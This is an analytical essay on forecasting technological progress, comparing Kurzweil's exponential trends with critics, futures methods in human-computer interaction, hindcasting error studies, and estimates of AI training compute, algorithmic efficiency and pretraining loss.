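The other objection was that growth in nature always meets a limit. Modis argued that even a series of S-curves, each taking over from the last, adds up to one larger S-curve. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but his models put that limit more than a century away. His argument is the stronger one here, at least for planners, whose projects will end long before then.

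But a planner also needs the next paradigm to arrive on time, and a distant limit doesn't guarantee that. In 2001 Kurzweil thought it obvious that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, would succeed the flat chip. Manufacturers now stack memory chips in layers, but most of the gain in computing per dollar since 2001 has come from graphics processors, which are still made of silicon transistors and do many simple calculations at once. The trend continued without the successor he had named, which is some evidence for the law but also suggests that it is a poor guide to what to build.

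### Allen on the difficulty of understanding

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in *MIT Technology Review*. They accepted that hardware might keep improving, but thought nobody could write a program with human-level intelligence without first understanding how human thought works. As scientists learn more about a natural system such as the brain, they find more special cases and have to make their theories more elaborate. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake".

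In terms of Kurzweil's model, the brake means that people no longer add to knowledge in proportion to W. Suppose they add to it in proportion to the square root of W. Without extra spending, knowledge then grows only as the square of time, far slower than exponentially. If spending grows exponentially at rate k, knowledge grows exponentially at rate 2k, but its doubling time stays fixed instead of shrinking.

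Kurzweil replied in the same magazine about a week later. He pointed out that software improves too, and cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the human genome holds only about 800 million bytes of information, or about 50 million after compression.

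The software example is impressive, but it covers a single well-defined mathematical problem, whereas Allen was asking about intelligence. The genome argument is weaker, because a short recipe can still be very hard to work out, and the genome needs a developing body and years of experience to produce a brain.

Events since 2011 have gone against Allen on the main point. Engineers built language models by training large neural networks on text, without a theory of human thought, and they still only partly understand how the models work. Kurzweil was closer on the result than on the method. He had mentioned neural networks that would learn by reading, but in 2001 he called copying the brain's design the "most compelling" route. He expected "nanobots", robots the size of blood cells, to be scanning brains from the inside by 2030.

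Allen's brake seems to apply to hardware. Bloom and his co-authors found that the chip industry kept increasing density only by employing more and more researchers. The doubling time of computing per dollar has also not shrunk since 2000. Both facts fit the version of the model in which discoveries get harder and rising spending offsets the added difficulty.

### Mankoff, Rode and Faste's proposal

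In 2013 Jennifer Mankoff criticized near-term research on her group's website. That year she also proposed a remedy with the anthropologist Jennifer Rode and the designer Haakon Faste in *Looking Past Yesterday's Tomorrow*, a paper at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The paper offers one explanation for the near-term view. Exponential trends move faster than people intuitively expect, so researchers who believe they are looking well ahead may be designing for a world that is nearly here.

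Good evidence supports the point about intuition. The paper cites a 1975 experiment in which Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series of numbers and graphs that grew exponentially. It was not unusual for two thirds of the participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them first did not help. But even researchers who understand exponential growth perfectly still have reasons to stay close to the present. A grant may last three years, and a user study needs something that works today.

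Mankoff and her co-authors proposed borrowing methods from futures studies. *The Futures Toolkit*, a British government guide, lists many of those now in use, and a few give the flavour:

- In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers a series of questionnaires. After each round the organisers report the answers back to the panel, and members can revise their views without having to defend them face to face.
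- In scenario work, a group writes several different accounts of the future and asks how a plan would fare in each.
- In backcasting, people describe a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead to it.
- In a Futures Wheel, a group writes one change in the middle of a page, its direct consequences in a ring around it, and the consequences of those in the next ring.

The three researchers ran their own Delphi exercise on sustainability, which showed that researchers in human-computer interaction could use the method. The exercise could not establish whether the method produces better forecasts or designs, because that would take years and a comparison with another way of choosing projects. On Make4all, Mankoff called the study "truly, a limited piece of work" and said it was there mostly as a demonstration and to satisfy reviewers.

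Mankoff began work on the idea in 2009 and submitted versions to CHI in 2011 and 2012 and then to two other conferences, all of which were rejected. She thought the objections to the first version were right. Reviewers at a design conference listed theories the paper had ignored and criticised the new study. Reviewers at a conference on ubiquitous computing questioned whether the subject belonged there. CHI accepted the fifth version with minor changes, after reviews that seemed to Mankoff to come from people in futures studies. She wondered whether repeated submission had led to acceptance by chance, as a statistical test will eventually come out positive if run often enough, but she thought the paper had also improved. Her account suggests that research also stays near the present because reviewers know how to judge a prototype but few know how to judge a forecast.

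Epp, Moesgen and colleagues (2022), in *Reinventing the Wheel*, considered a Delphi study too burdensome for a design team and noted that building scenarios in the usual way takes months. They adapted the Futures Wheel into a half-day workshop called Future Ripples, in which a team looks for early signs of change, picks a "what if" question and maps its consequences. They developed the format over four workshops and concluded that it helped teams imagine varied and plausible futures. They based this conclusion on their own notes, an online form and one interview, so the study reports that the workshop went well but did not test anyone's foresight.

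### One future or several

Kurzweil forecasts a single future because he thinks small events don't alter the large trend. Each new computer depends on competition and luck, yet the points on his chart fall close to a smooth curve. In his reply to Allen, he compared this to a gas, whose molecules move unpredictably while the gas as a whole follows simple laws. If that is right, a planner can forecast from the curve without considering alternative futures.

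Researchers in futures studies, as Epp and colleagues explain, assume instead that human choices, inventions and chance all help to decide what happens. They write several scenarios to make people aware of the possibilities, without trying to pick the most likely one. Mankoff believes inventors have a moral duty to think through the effects of their work, and says that comparing possible futures gave her a satisfactory way to do so for the first time.

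The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly forecasting different things. Kurzweil's method suits a quantity such as calculations per dollar, which many companies are trying to increase, but it is much less suited to predicting how people will use computers. Alan Kay's estimate of when chips would be small enough for a notebook computer was reasonable, but children did not get the Dynabook he had imagined. Epp and colleagues mention a similar error in sub-Saharan Africa, where technologists did not foresee that a new technology might stay with large companies and not reach the wider public.

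Planning for several scenarios also protects a planner who has the growth rate wrong. Someone who trusted Kurzweil's curve in 2001 would have expected a $1,000 computer in 2023 to be at least 30 times as powerful as it was. A planner who had also considered a slower scenario would at least have asked which parts of the design could work with less computing power.

Haakon Faste combines the two approaches. In O'Reilly's *Haakon Faste on designing for a “post-human” world*, he says people are approaching a "post-human" state, in which genetic engineering, life extension and minds copied into computers will give them abilities far beyond those that evolution gave them. People will then be shaping their own nature with tools that somebody designed. He argues that designers always serve some power and spread its values through what they make, so they need to know their own values and be ready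 to push back. Otherwise, a few powerful interests could end up owning the data and the thinking.

Faste went further in a 2016 essay for *Fast Company*. He cited Kurzweil's estimate of 20,000 years of progress and asked what designers should do if machines come to exceed human intelligence. He thought human-centred design, which begins from the needs of a product's users, would no longer be enough, because designers would also have to consider the wider world and perhaps the welfare of the machines. He also doubted that designers could safely keep to their usual practice of building a rough version and improving it. That works for an app, but there may be no second attempt with a technology that could destroy a civilisation. He therefore wanted designers to examine every scenario they could think of before building.

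Faste takes one forecast of what machines will be able to do and asks for many forecasts of what might follow. This is a sensible division of labour, but any error in the first forecast carries over into the others. His warning about prototypes also fits poorly with the history of design research. The researchers at Xerox PARC missed some important uses of personal computers even though they worked on early ones every day, and people writing scenarios in advance would probably miss more.

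### How the field has treated the future since

Twelve years after the paper by Mankoff, Rode and Faste, *Let's Talk Futures* (Sanchez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how far the field had moved. The team searched 11 leading conferences, journals and magazines in human-computer interaction for articles from 2008 to 2023 that contained words about the future, and found 11,587. To focus on influential work, they kept articles that had at least 50 citations or were among the 15% most cited of their year, which left 2,621. Four researchers then sorted these by reading the passages about the future in each introduction, discussion and conclusion. They practised on shared batches until they agreed well, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

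| Treatment of the future | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive: describes a future in some depth, including its social or ethical side | 205 | 8% |
| Fleeting: a sentence or two, usually about the technology in the article | 259 | 10% |
| None, or only plans for further research | 2,157 | 82% |

These numbers are low for a field that often describes itself as inventing the future, especially since the search had already selected articles that mention it. The fleeting passages were mostly hopeful and tended to present technology as the cause of change. In a typical one, the researchers imagine that everyone will one day carry their device. Comprehensive articles did become more common from 2012, peaked in 2017, and were increasing again in the 2020s.

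Sanchez and colleagues found that even among the 205 comprehensive articles, only a few considered the long term in any detail. Most spoke vaguely of "the long term" without naming a period such as five years or a decade. Many used design fiction, which explores a possible technology by telling a story about it, but these stories often extrapolated linearly from present technology and society. The researchers attribute this to the focus on technology, because authors who start from a particular device seldom look past the period in which it will be new.

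The best of these articles examined how particular people would live in the future described, which exponential forecasts cannot do. In one, Harrington and Dillahunt invited students to imagine technologies for a better world. The students found it hard to picture any future without racism, and every future they designed included some form of it.

The review covers only well-cited work, and citations take time to build up, so it may miss a recent change. It also counts only what authors wrote about the future, not what they assumed. A researcher who builds a prototype around an expensive sensor, trusting that it will soon be cheap, is relying on an exponential trend without mentioning it. But the counts support Mankoff's complaint that the field seldom looks far ahead. They offer less support for her remedy, since Sanchez and colleagues found that human-computer interaction and futures studies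 still had little contact, citing the 2013 Delphi study as one of the few exceptions.

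## Forecast errors across some fifty technologies

Kurzweil and Modis argued mostly about how well a curve fitted events that had already happened. A stricter test, called hindcasting, is to pick a past year, forecast what came later using only the data available up to then, and measure the error. The physicist J. Doyne Farmer took part in two such tests in the 2010s, which covered dozens of technologies, including transistors and beer.

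### Moore's law against Wright's law

In its general form, Moore's law applies to any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time. If a is the yearly rate of decline, the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit after t years is

cost = B · e^(−at)

where B is the cost at the start. Wright's law makes cost depend on production instead. Theodore Wright reported in 1936 that aeroplanes became cheaper by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. In symbols,

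cost = B · x^(−w)

where x is cumulative production (every unit made so far) and B is now the cost of the first unit. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 20% as a typical fall per doubling. The usual explanation is that people learn by making things. The difference matters to planners. Under Moore's law they only have to wait, but under Wright's law costs stop falling when customers stop buying.

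In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of unbroken data on cost and production. They fitted each law to the data before a chosen year, forecast the years after it, and repeated this for other years. One law fitted the past well but forecast badly, so they dropped it. The other five produced 37,745 forecast errors.

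Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The estimated error of a typical forecast was about 20% after five years, a factor of 1.5 after ten and nearly a factor of three after twenty. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. The costs of computers and beer fell along the same kind of curve, though computer costs fell faster.

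The near tie has a simple explanation, which Devendra Sahal put forward in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g, Moore's law is equivalent to Wright's law with w = a/g. For example, if production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 7% a year, and a chart of costs cannot distinguish the effect of time from that of production. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for almost all of their technologies. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that forecasts from the two laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

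Wright's law and Moore's law would give different forecasts if production grew more slowly. If production began doubling every six years instead of every three, the cost would fall by less than 4% a year under Wright's law but still by 7% under Moore's law. The 62 technologies included too few such cases to show which law would be right. The same ambiguity affects AI, because companies have greatly increased their spending on it over the same years that people have measured its progress.

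### How errors grow with distance

A planner also needs to know how wrong a particular forecast is likely to be. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) derives a formula for this and tests it on 53 technologies, selected from an initial 66 because their costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Almost three quarters of the 53 were chemicals or metals.

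Their model is a random walk with drift. Let y be the natural logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year it changes by

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The noise n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Nagy and colleagues had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost, which assumes that costs return to the line after an unusually good or bad year. In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so every shock shifts all later values.

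To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift from the last m yearly changes and extend it from the latest value for τ years. Two kinds of error add up:

- New shocks arrive every year. Over τ years their variances add up to K²τ.
- The estimated drift is itself slightly wrong, with variance K²/m. The forecast repeats that mistake every year for τ years, which contributes K²τ²/m.

The variance of the forecast error is therefore

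K² · (τ + τ²/m)

Most of the error in short-range forecasts comes from new shocks. Uncertainty about the drift contributes as much error as the shocks when the forecast horizon, τ, equals the length of the record, m, and more at longer horizons.

The formula assumes the forecaster knows K. In practice, forecasters estimate K from the same short record, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3) and makes very large errors more common. With five yearly changes the multiplier is 2, and with 16 it is 1.15.

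Farmer and Lafond based each forecast on only five yearly changes, so that even short records would yield many forecasts. They made 6,391 in total, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because shocks are not independent, and a good year tends to follow another good year. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter, θ, to account for this, and a value of 0.63 made the model fit the data at nearly all horizons. However, they chose that value to match the errors, and averaging the estimates for individual technologies gave only 0.25. The model's agreement with the size of the errors is therefore partly a result of fitting, but the way the errors grow with the horizon is a real finding.

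Forecasts kept improving as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record from 4 to 16 years, which suggests that rates of improvement were fairly stable. If the rates had changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no clear bias. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this.

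Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable:

| Technology | Cost halved about every | Yearly noise K |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 10 months | 0.83 |
| Hard disks | 14 months | 0.32 |
| Transistors | 17 months | 0.24 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 18 months | 0.38 |
| Solar panels | 7 years | 0.15 |
| PVC plastic | 10 years | 0.06 |

With a K of 0.06, the value at the end of a typical year is within about 6% of what the trend would have given, while with a K of 0.83 it may be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

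Solar panels show how much uncertainty remains even with a long record. Their price per watt fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, to $0.82. Based on 33 yearly price changes, the model's central forecast for 2030 is about $0.15 in 2013 dollars, with a 5% chance that the price will be at or above its 2013 level.

### An error range for AI

AI has a much shorter record. METR's estimate that the time horizon doubles every seven months covers 2019 to 2025, which gives six yearly changes (m = 6). At that rate, the logarithm of the time horizon grows by an average of 1.19 a year. The formula applies equally well to rising quantities.

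K has to be assumed, because six years of data are too few to measure it well. One option is 0.3, close to the figure for hard disks. Another comes from a straight line that Farmer and Lafond fitted to the noise and speed of all 53 technologies. Extending that line to AI's growth rate gives about 0.9.

If K is 0.3 and the forecast is for five years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 5 + 25/6, or 9.17. The standard deviation is 0.3 times the square root of 9.17, or 0.91. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either way, or 1.78 on the logarithmic scale, so it runs from the central forecast divided by 5.9 to the central forecast multiplied by 5.9.

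| Years ahead | Growth if the trend continues | 95% range if K = 0.3 (assumed) | 95% range if K = 0.9 (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3-fold | 1.7 to 6.2 | 0.5 to 22 |
| 3 | 35-fold | 10 to 120 | 0.8 to 1,500 |
| 5 | 380-fold | 64 to 2,300 | 1.8 to 79,000 |

With the higher noise figure, a five-year forecast is nearly useless, but the lower figure looks more realistic. Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of 3.9-fold growth in 2024 and 6.5-fold in 2025 differ by about as much as one would expect with a K of 0.36, though two years are very little evidence. The higher figure also depends on extending a fitted line beyond the fastest technology in the sample.

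Even at 0.3, the range is wide. Starting from the 12-hour horizon that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6, the range after five years runs from tasks that take a person four or five months to tasks that take more than 13 years. A doubling time of 10 months over those five years would produce the low end, and one of 5.4 months would produce the high end.

These ranges are also too narrow because they treat K as known and each year's shock as independent. If K is estimated from the six-year record and shocks are as correlated as Farmer and Lafond found, the five-year range widens to roughly 19 to 7,700. The formula also leaves out the uncertainty in METR's measurements.

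More frequent testing would do little to narrow the range. The estimated drift is the total change over the record divided by its length, so it depends only on the first and last points. Monthly results would improve the estimate of K, but a much better estimate of the drift requires more years of data. This limits anyone planning a five-year project on a six-year record, because nearly half of the variance five years ahead comes from uncertainty about the drift.

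### Why technologies improve at different rates

An error range describes how a trend has behaved but doesn't explain why the trend exists. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, offer an explanation based on how inventors work. They wanted to explain why the performance of 28 kinds of technology had improved exponentially, but at rates ranging from 3% to 65% a year.

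In their model, inventors create new ideas by combining old ones, often by analogy. The Wright brothers, for instance, drew on bicycles, birds and windmills to work out how to control an aeroplane. Suppose there is a shared pool of N ideas and each is paired with another once a year. That makes N/2 attempts, and if a share P of them succeed, the pool grows by a factor of 1 + P/2 every year. That is exponential growth at a rate

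K* = ln(1 + P/2)

(The asterisk distinguishes this rate from the noise K.) With P at 0.25, the pool grows by 12.5% a year. Basnet and Magee chose that value of P for their simulation and did not measure it, so the model explains the shape of the curve better than its growth rate.

Growth from recombining a fixed set of ideas eventually levels off in an S-curve. If each derived idea may use a basic idea only once, ten basic ideas allow at most 1,023 combinations. Growth resumes when scientists discover a new basic idea, which depends on better instruments from technology. In simulations that began with five basic ideas and gained new ones slowly, progress came in bursts, and the average growth rate was less than half what it would otherwise have been. This pattern resembles Kurzweil's series of paradigms, but with pauses between them.

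All technologies draw on the same pool, so something else must explain why they improve at such different rates. One factor is how strongly their parts interact. Basnet and Magee took this part of the model from McNerney and colleagues, who imagined a machine in which changing one component affects d components, counting itself. An engineer picks a component at random, and all d affected components get new, random costs. The engineer keeps the change only if their total cost falls. The more components a change affects, the less likely it is that the total will improve. After many attempts n, the cost falls roughly as

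cost ∝ n^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If γ is 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts when d is 1, eight times as many when d is 3, and 64 times as many when d is 6. With d at 3, each doubling of attempts cuts the cost by 21%, which is close to the 20% typical of Wright's law. McNerney and colleagues also found that a few hard-to-improve components can hold back the whole machine, which then improves in occasional jumps.

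The other factor is scaling, or how much performance changes when engineers alter a dimension. If they halve the size of the features on a chip, it can do about eight times as many calculations per second in the same volume, because performance varies with the inverse cube of the size. An engine's power for its volume changes at most in proportion to its size. Let A be this exponent, ignoring its sign. The rate at which a technology improves is then

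rate = A · K* / d

Chips improve about seven times as fast as combustion engines. Scaling accounts for a factor of about three, which would leave a factor of just over two for interactions between parts. That is plausible, since engineers can isolate the parts of a chip much more easily than the parts of an engine, which have to pass large amounts of power between them and get rid of waste heat.

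Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the effect of interactions on 27 technologies. In about 100 of the most-cited patents for each technology, they counted six words or word stems that tend to signal conflicts between parts, such as "prevent" and "overcome". Technologies whose patents used these words less often improved faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for a little under a third of the variation in rates. Counting words is a crude way to measure engineering, but the result supports the model. So does Farmer and Lafond's finding that faster-improving technologies are noisier, because low interaction or strong scaling should amplify random variation along with progress.

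The model assumes that every idea gets a new chance to combine each year, so the number of attempts must grow as fast as the pool of ideas. If inventors made the same number of attempts every year, ideas would accumulate only linearly. Basnet and Magee point out that patents and research spending have grown roughly exponentially, which agrees with what Bloom and his co-authors found for chips.

### Applying the results to AI

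For a project lasting a few years, these studies justify starting from the measured trend and putting a range around it. Anyone can check the record of extrapolation, which is not true of most expert forecasts. Experts also underestimated nuclear power costs in the United States by about a factor of three for several decades.

But these errors probably understate the risk that a trend will break, because the sample favors technologies that kept improving. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 technologies because their full records showed no significant improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to exclude. Farmer and Lafond also used whatever data they could find, and technologies that fail early seldom leave long price records. The sample also omitted processor clock speed, which stopped rising when Dennard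 scaling ended.

The measurements also differ. Both hindcasting studies forecast the cost of a unit, such as a transistor or a kilowatt-hour, and Basnet and Magee studied the performance of technologies such as batteries and electric motors. A watt has a fixed definition, while a time horizon depends on which tasks the testers choose and how they time people doing them. The older measures are imperfect too, since a television from 1980 is a different product from one made in 1950. METR's trend is also faster than anything in Farmer and Lafond's sample, including DNA sequencing. Basnet and Magee's equation can't make up for the lack of a comparable case, because K* is known only approximately and A and d would be hard to define for a language model.

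INET Oxford, the institute where Farmer and Lafond did much of this work, has announced a programme on how quickly AI tools spread and how their capabilities improve. Its researchers already forecast how widely people will adopt a technology, using S-curves instead of exponentials. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to forecast the world's solar electricity in 2050. Even with decades of data on solar power, the 90% range runs from 18,000 to 290,000 terawatt-hours a year, a 16-fold difference.

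## Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Moore could forecast a slower doubling time in 1975 because he had separated the causes of growth in chip complexity and noticed that one was nearly exhausted. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, names two causes of AI's growth: companies use more computation to train models, and researchers learn to get more out of the same amount of computation. More computation requires chip factories, data centres and power lines, which take years to build. Better training methods are mostly know-how and can spread much faster. How long the AI trend can last therefore depends partly on which cause has contributed more.

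### Estimating the two inputs

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Anyone who knows the model's design can estimate it with

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model processes in training. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI published both numbers for its 2020 model GPT-3. With 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, its training took about 3 × 10^23 operations.

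Someone who knows the hardware can instead multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the running time and the share of the top speed that training achieves, often about 40%. AI companies now rarely publish either set of numbers. Ritchie reports that indirect estimates by the research group Epoch AI can be off by up to a factor of 30. Researchers have no estimate for half the models, including nearly all of the past year's leading ones.

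Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by comparing the compute needed to reach the same performance at different dates. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 a newer network could match its accuracy with 44 times less compute, so the amount needed had halved about every 16 months.

Multiplying the two inputs gives "effective compute":

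effective compute = C · E

Here E is efficiency relative to a chosen starting year. If compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency triples, effective compute grows twelvefold. The doubling times combine as

1/T = 1/T_C + 1/T_E

so a six-month doubling of compute and an eight-month doubling of efficiency together double effective compute every 3.4 months.

The inputs aren't quite independent, although the formula treats them as if they were. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses improvements that help large training runs much more than small ones. In its hypothetical example, a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network for each token, is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary design at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. With such improvements, a company that trains a larger model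 also gains efficiency, and no single value of E is right for every size of model.

### The 2018 extrapolation

*AI and Compute*, published in May 2018 by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that DeepMind presented in October 2017. Moore's law would have given about sixfold growth over the same period. Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would soon stop, though they did not promise that it would last.

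Multiplying AlexNet's training compute by 300,000 gives roughly 1.5 × 10^23 operations for AlphaGo Zero. The table compares later models with what a planner would have predicted by extending the trend line.

| Model | Operations if the trend had held | Operations used, as estimated | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 | about 270-fold |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 9 × 10^28 | 2 × 10^25 | about 4,000-fold |
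| Grok 4, July 2025 | 3 × 10^31 | 5 × 10^26 | about 50,000-fold |

By December 2026 the line would have reached 8 × 10^32 operations. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, does about 10^15 operations per second at the precision normally used in training. A company would need about 240 billion H100s running at 40% of that speed to finish a training run of this size in 100 days, and the chips alone would use almost 50 times as much electricity as the world generates. Newer chips would lower these figures several-fold, but the run would still be impossible.

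The trend was unsustainable because rising spending drove most of it. Compute was growing 11.5-fold a year while computing power per dollar was growing about 1.7-fold, so the cost of the largest run had to rise about sevenfold a year. At that rate, if the largest run cost $10 million in 2017, the largest in 2022 would cost around $170 billion. Early growth had been easy because researchers were moving from one or two graphics cards to hundreds of chips, an increase they could not keep repeating.

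A larger sample also gave a slower trend. In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, who went on to found Epoch AI, examined more than 100 systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. They treated AlphaGo Zero, the last point on OpenAI's line, as an outlier. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing by a factor of four to five a year. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* gives a matching figure for 2010 to 2024, a doubling every five to six months.

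Doubling every six months is still far faster than Moore's law, and that pace lasted for more than a decade. But over five years it gives about 1,000-fold growth, compared with about 200,000-fold for doubling every 3.4 months. A planner who relied on the 3.4-month rate in 2018 would have been right to expect exponential growth but would have designed for machines that nobody could build.

### How fast efficiency improves

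*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates for language models. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which means the compute needed halves every six months. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated a threefold improvement a year from falling prices. They looked only at models that anyone can download, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and removed the part of the decline that came from cheaper hardware.

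The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because one is a guess and Epoch AI's estimate of eight months had a 95% range of five to 14 months, equivalent to between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, December 2025) gives a higher estimate, with efficiency improving about sixfold a year. It put scores from many benchmarks on one scale and estimated how much less compute newer models needed to reach the same score. Part of the difference may come from what was measured. Epoch AI's earlier study measured how well models predict text, whereas benchmark scores also reflect everything companies do to a model after training it to predict text, including any training aimed at the benchmarks.

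The sixfold figure depends on outside estimates of training compute, so errors in those estimates also affect it. The choice between it and the older threefold figure matters to a planner because, over five years, threefold yearly gains multiply to about 240 and sixfold gains to about 7,800.

### Anthropic's figures for its own models

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a Chinese news report on the post, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan thinks a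 developer might stay at the frontier in future without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run.

Anthropic's figure is well below the published trend. If training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year from the estimate for GPT-4, the largest runs of December 2026 would use between 4 × 10^27 and 9 × 10^27 operations, at least 40 times Anthropic's figure.

The gap may be smaller for the very largest models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that a claim about "most" models allows for Anthropic's biggest, Mythos and Fable, to have used more compute. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, but now thinks they needed about half the hardware he had assumed. He also suspects that Anthropic trained them with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. An H100 does half as many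 operations per second at 16 bits, so the two corrections together cut his estimate to a quarter. Other companies may also use more compute than Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their data.

The correction lowers the compute estimates for recent Claude models on the published curves, but it changes the growth rate only if the recent estimates were further off than the older ones. Suppose two models a year apart have the same benchmark score, and outsiders estimate that the first used 6 × 10^26 operations and the second 10^26. They conclude that efficiency improved sixfold. If the first estimate was right but the second model really used a quarter of its estimate, the gain was 24-fold. If both estimates were too high by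 the same factor, the gain was still sixfold. Anthropic has not published figures for individual models, so outsiders cannot make the correction. Even so, it seems likely that compute has grown more slowly than the curves show and efficiency faster.

Compute still matters. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million hours of H100 time, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. Most of the money must go to other uses, such as serving customers, running experiments and generating training data. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it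 to find better algorithms.

### Pretraining loss

A company can also track its progress without counting operations. Language models go through a first stage called pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Researchers then test them on text kept out of the training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability p that it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in the test and average the negative logarithms:

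loss = −(1/n) · Σ ln p

A perfect predictor would score zero. This number is called the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 of the company's models, measured on its own code. He wanted AI companies to adopt loss as a shared measure for setting safety standards. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761. The typical probability that the models gave to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

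Nearly all of the second increase came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Loss falls as a power law in effective compute. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that loss fell roughly as C^(−0.05), where C is compute, so doubling compute lowered loss by about 3.4%. Steady declines in loss therefore require exponential growth in effective compute. Applied to OpenAI's models, this rule implies that effective pretraining compute grew only about 1.6-fold a year up to early 2026 and about 45-fold a year since. Those figures are rough, because the exponent comes from much older models and from web text instead of code. But 1.6-fold is so far below the usual rate of about twelvefold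 a year that OpenAI can't have been putting most of its gains into stronger pretraining during those years.

Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. The post also reports doubts about the data. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can shift the loss, and it tested the models on a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement.

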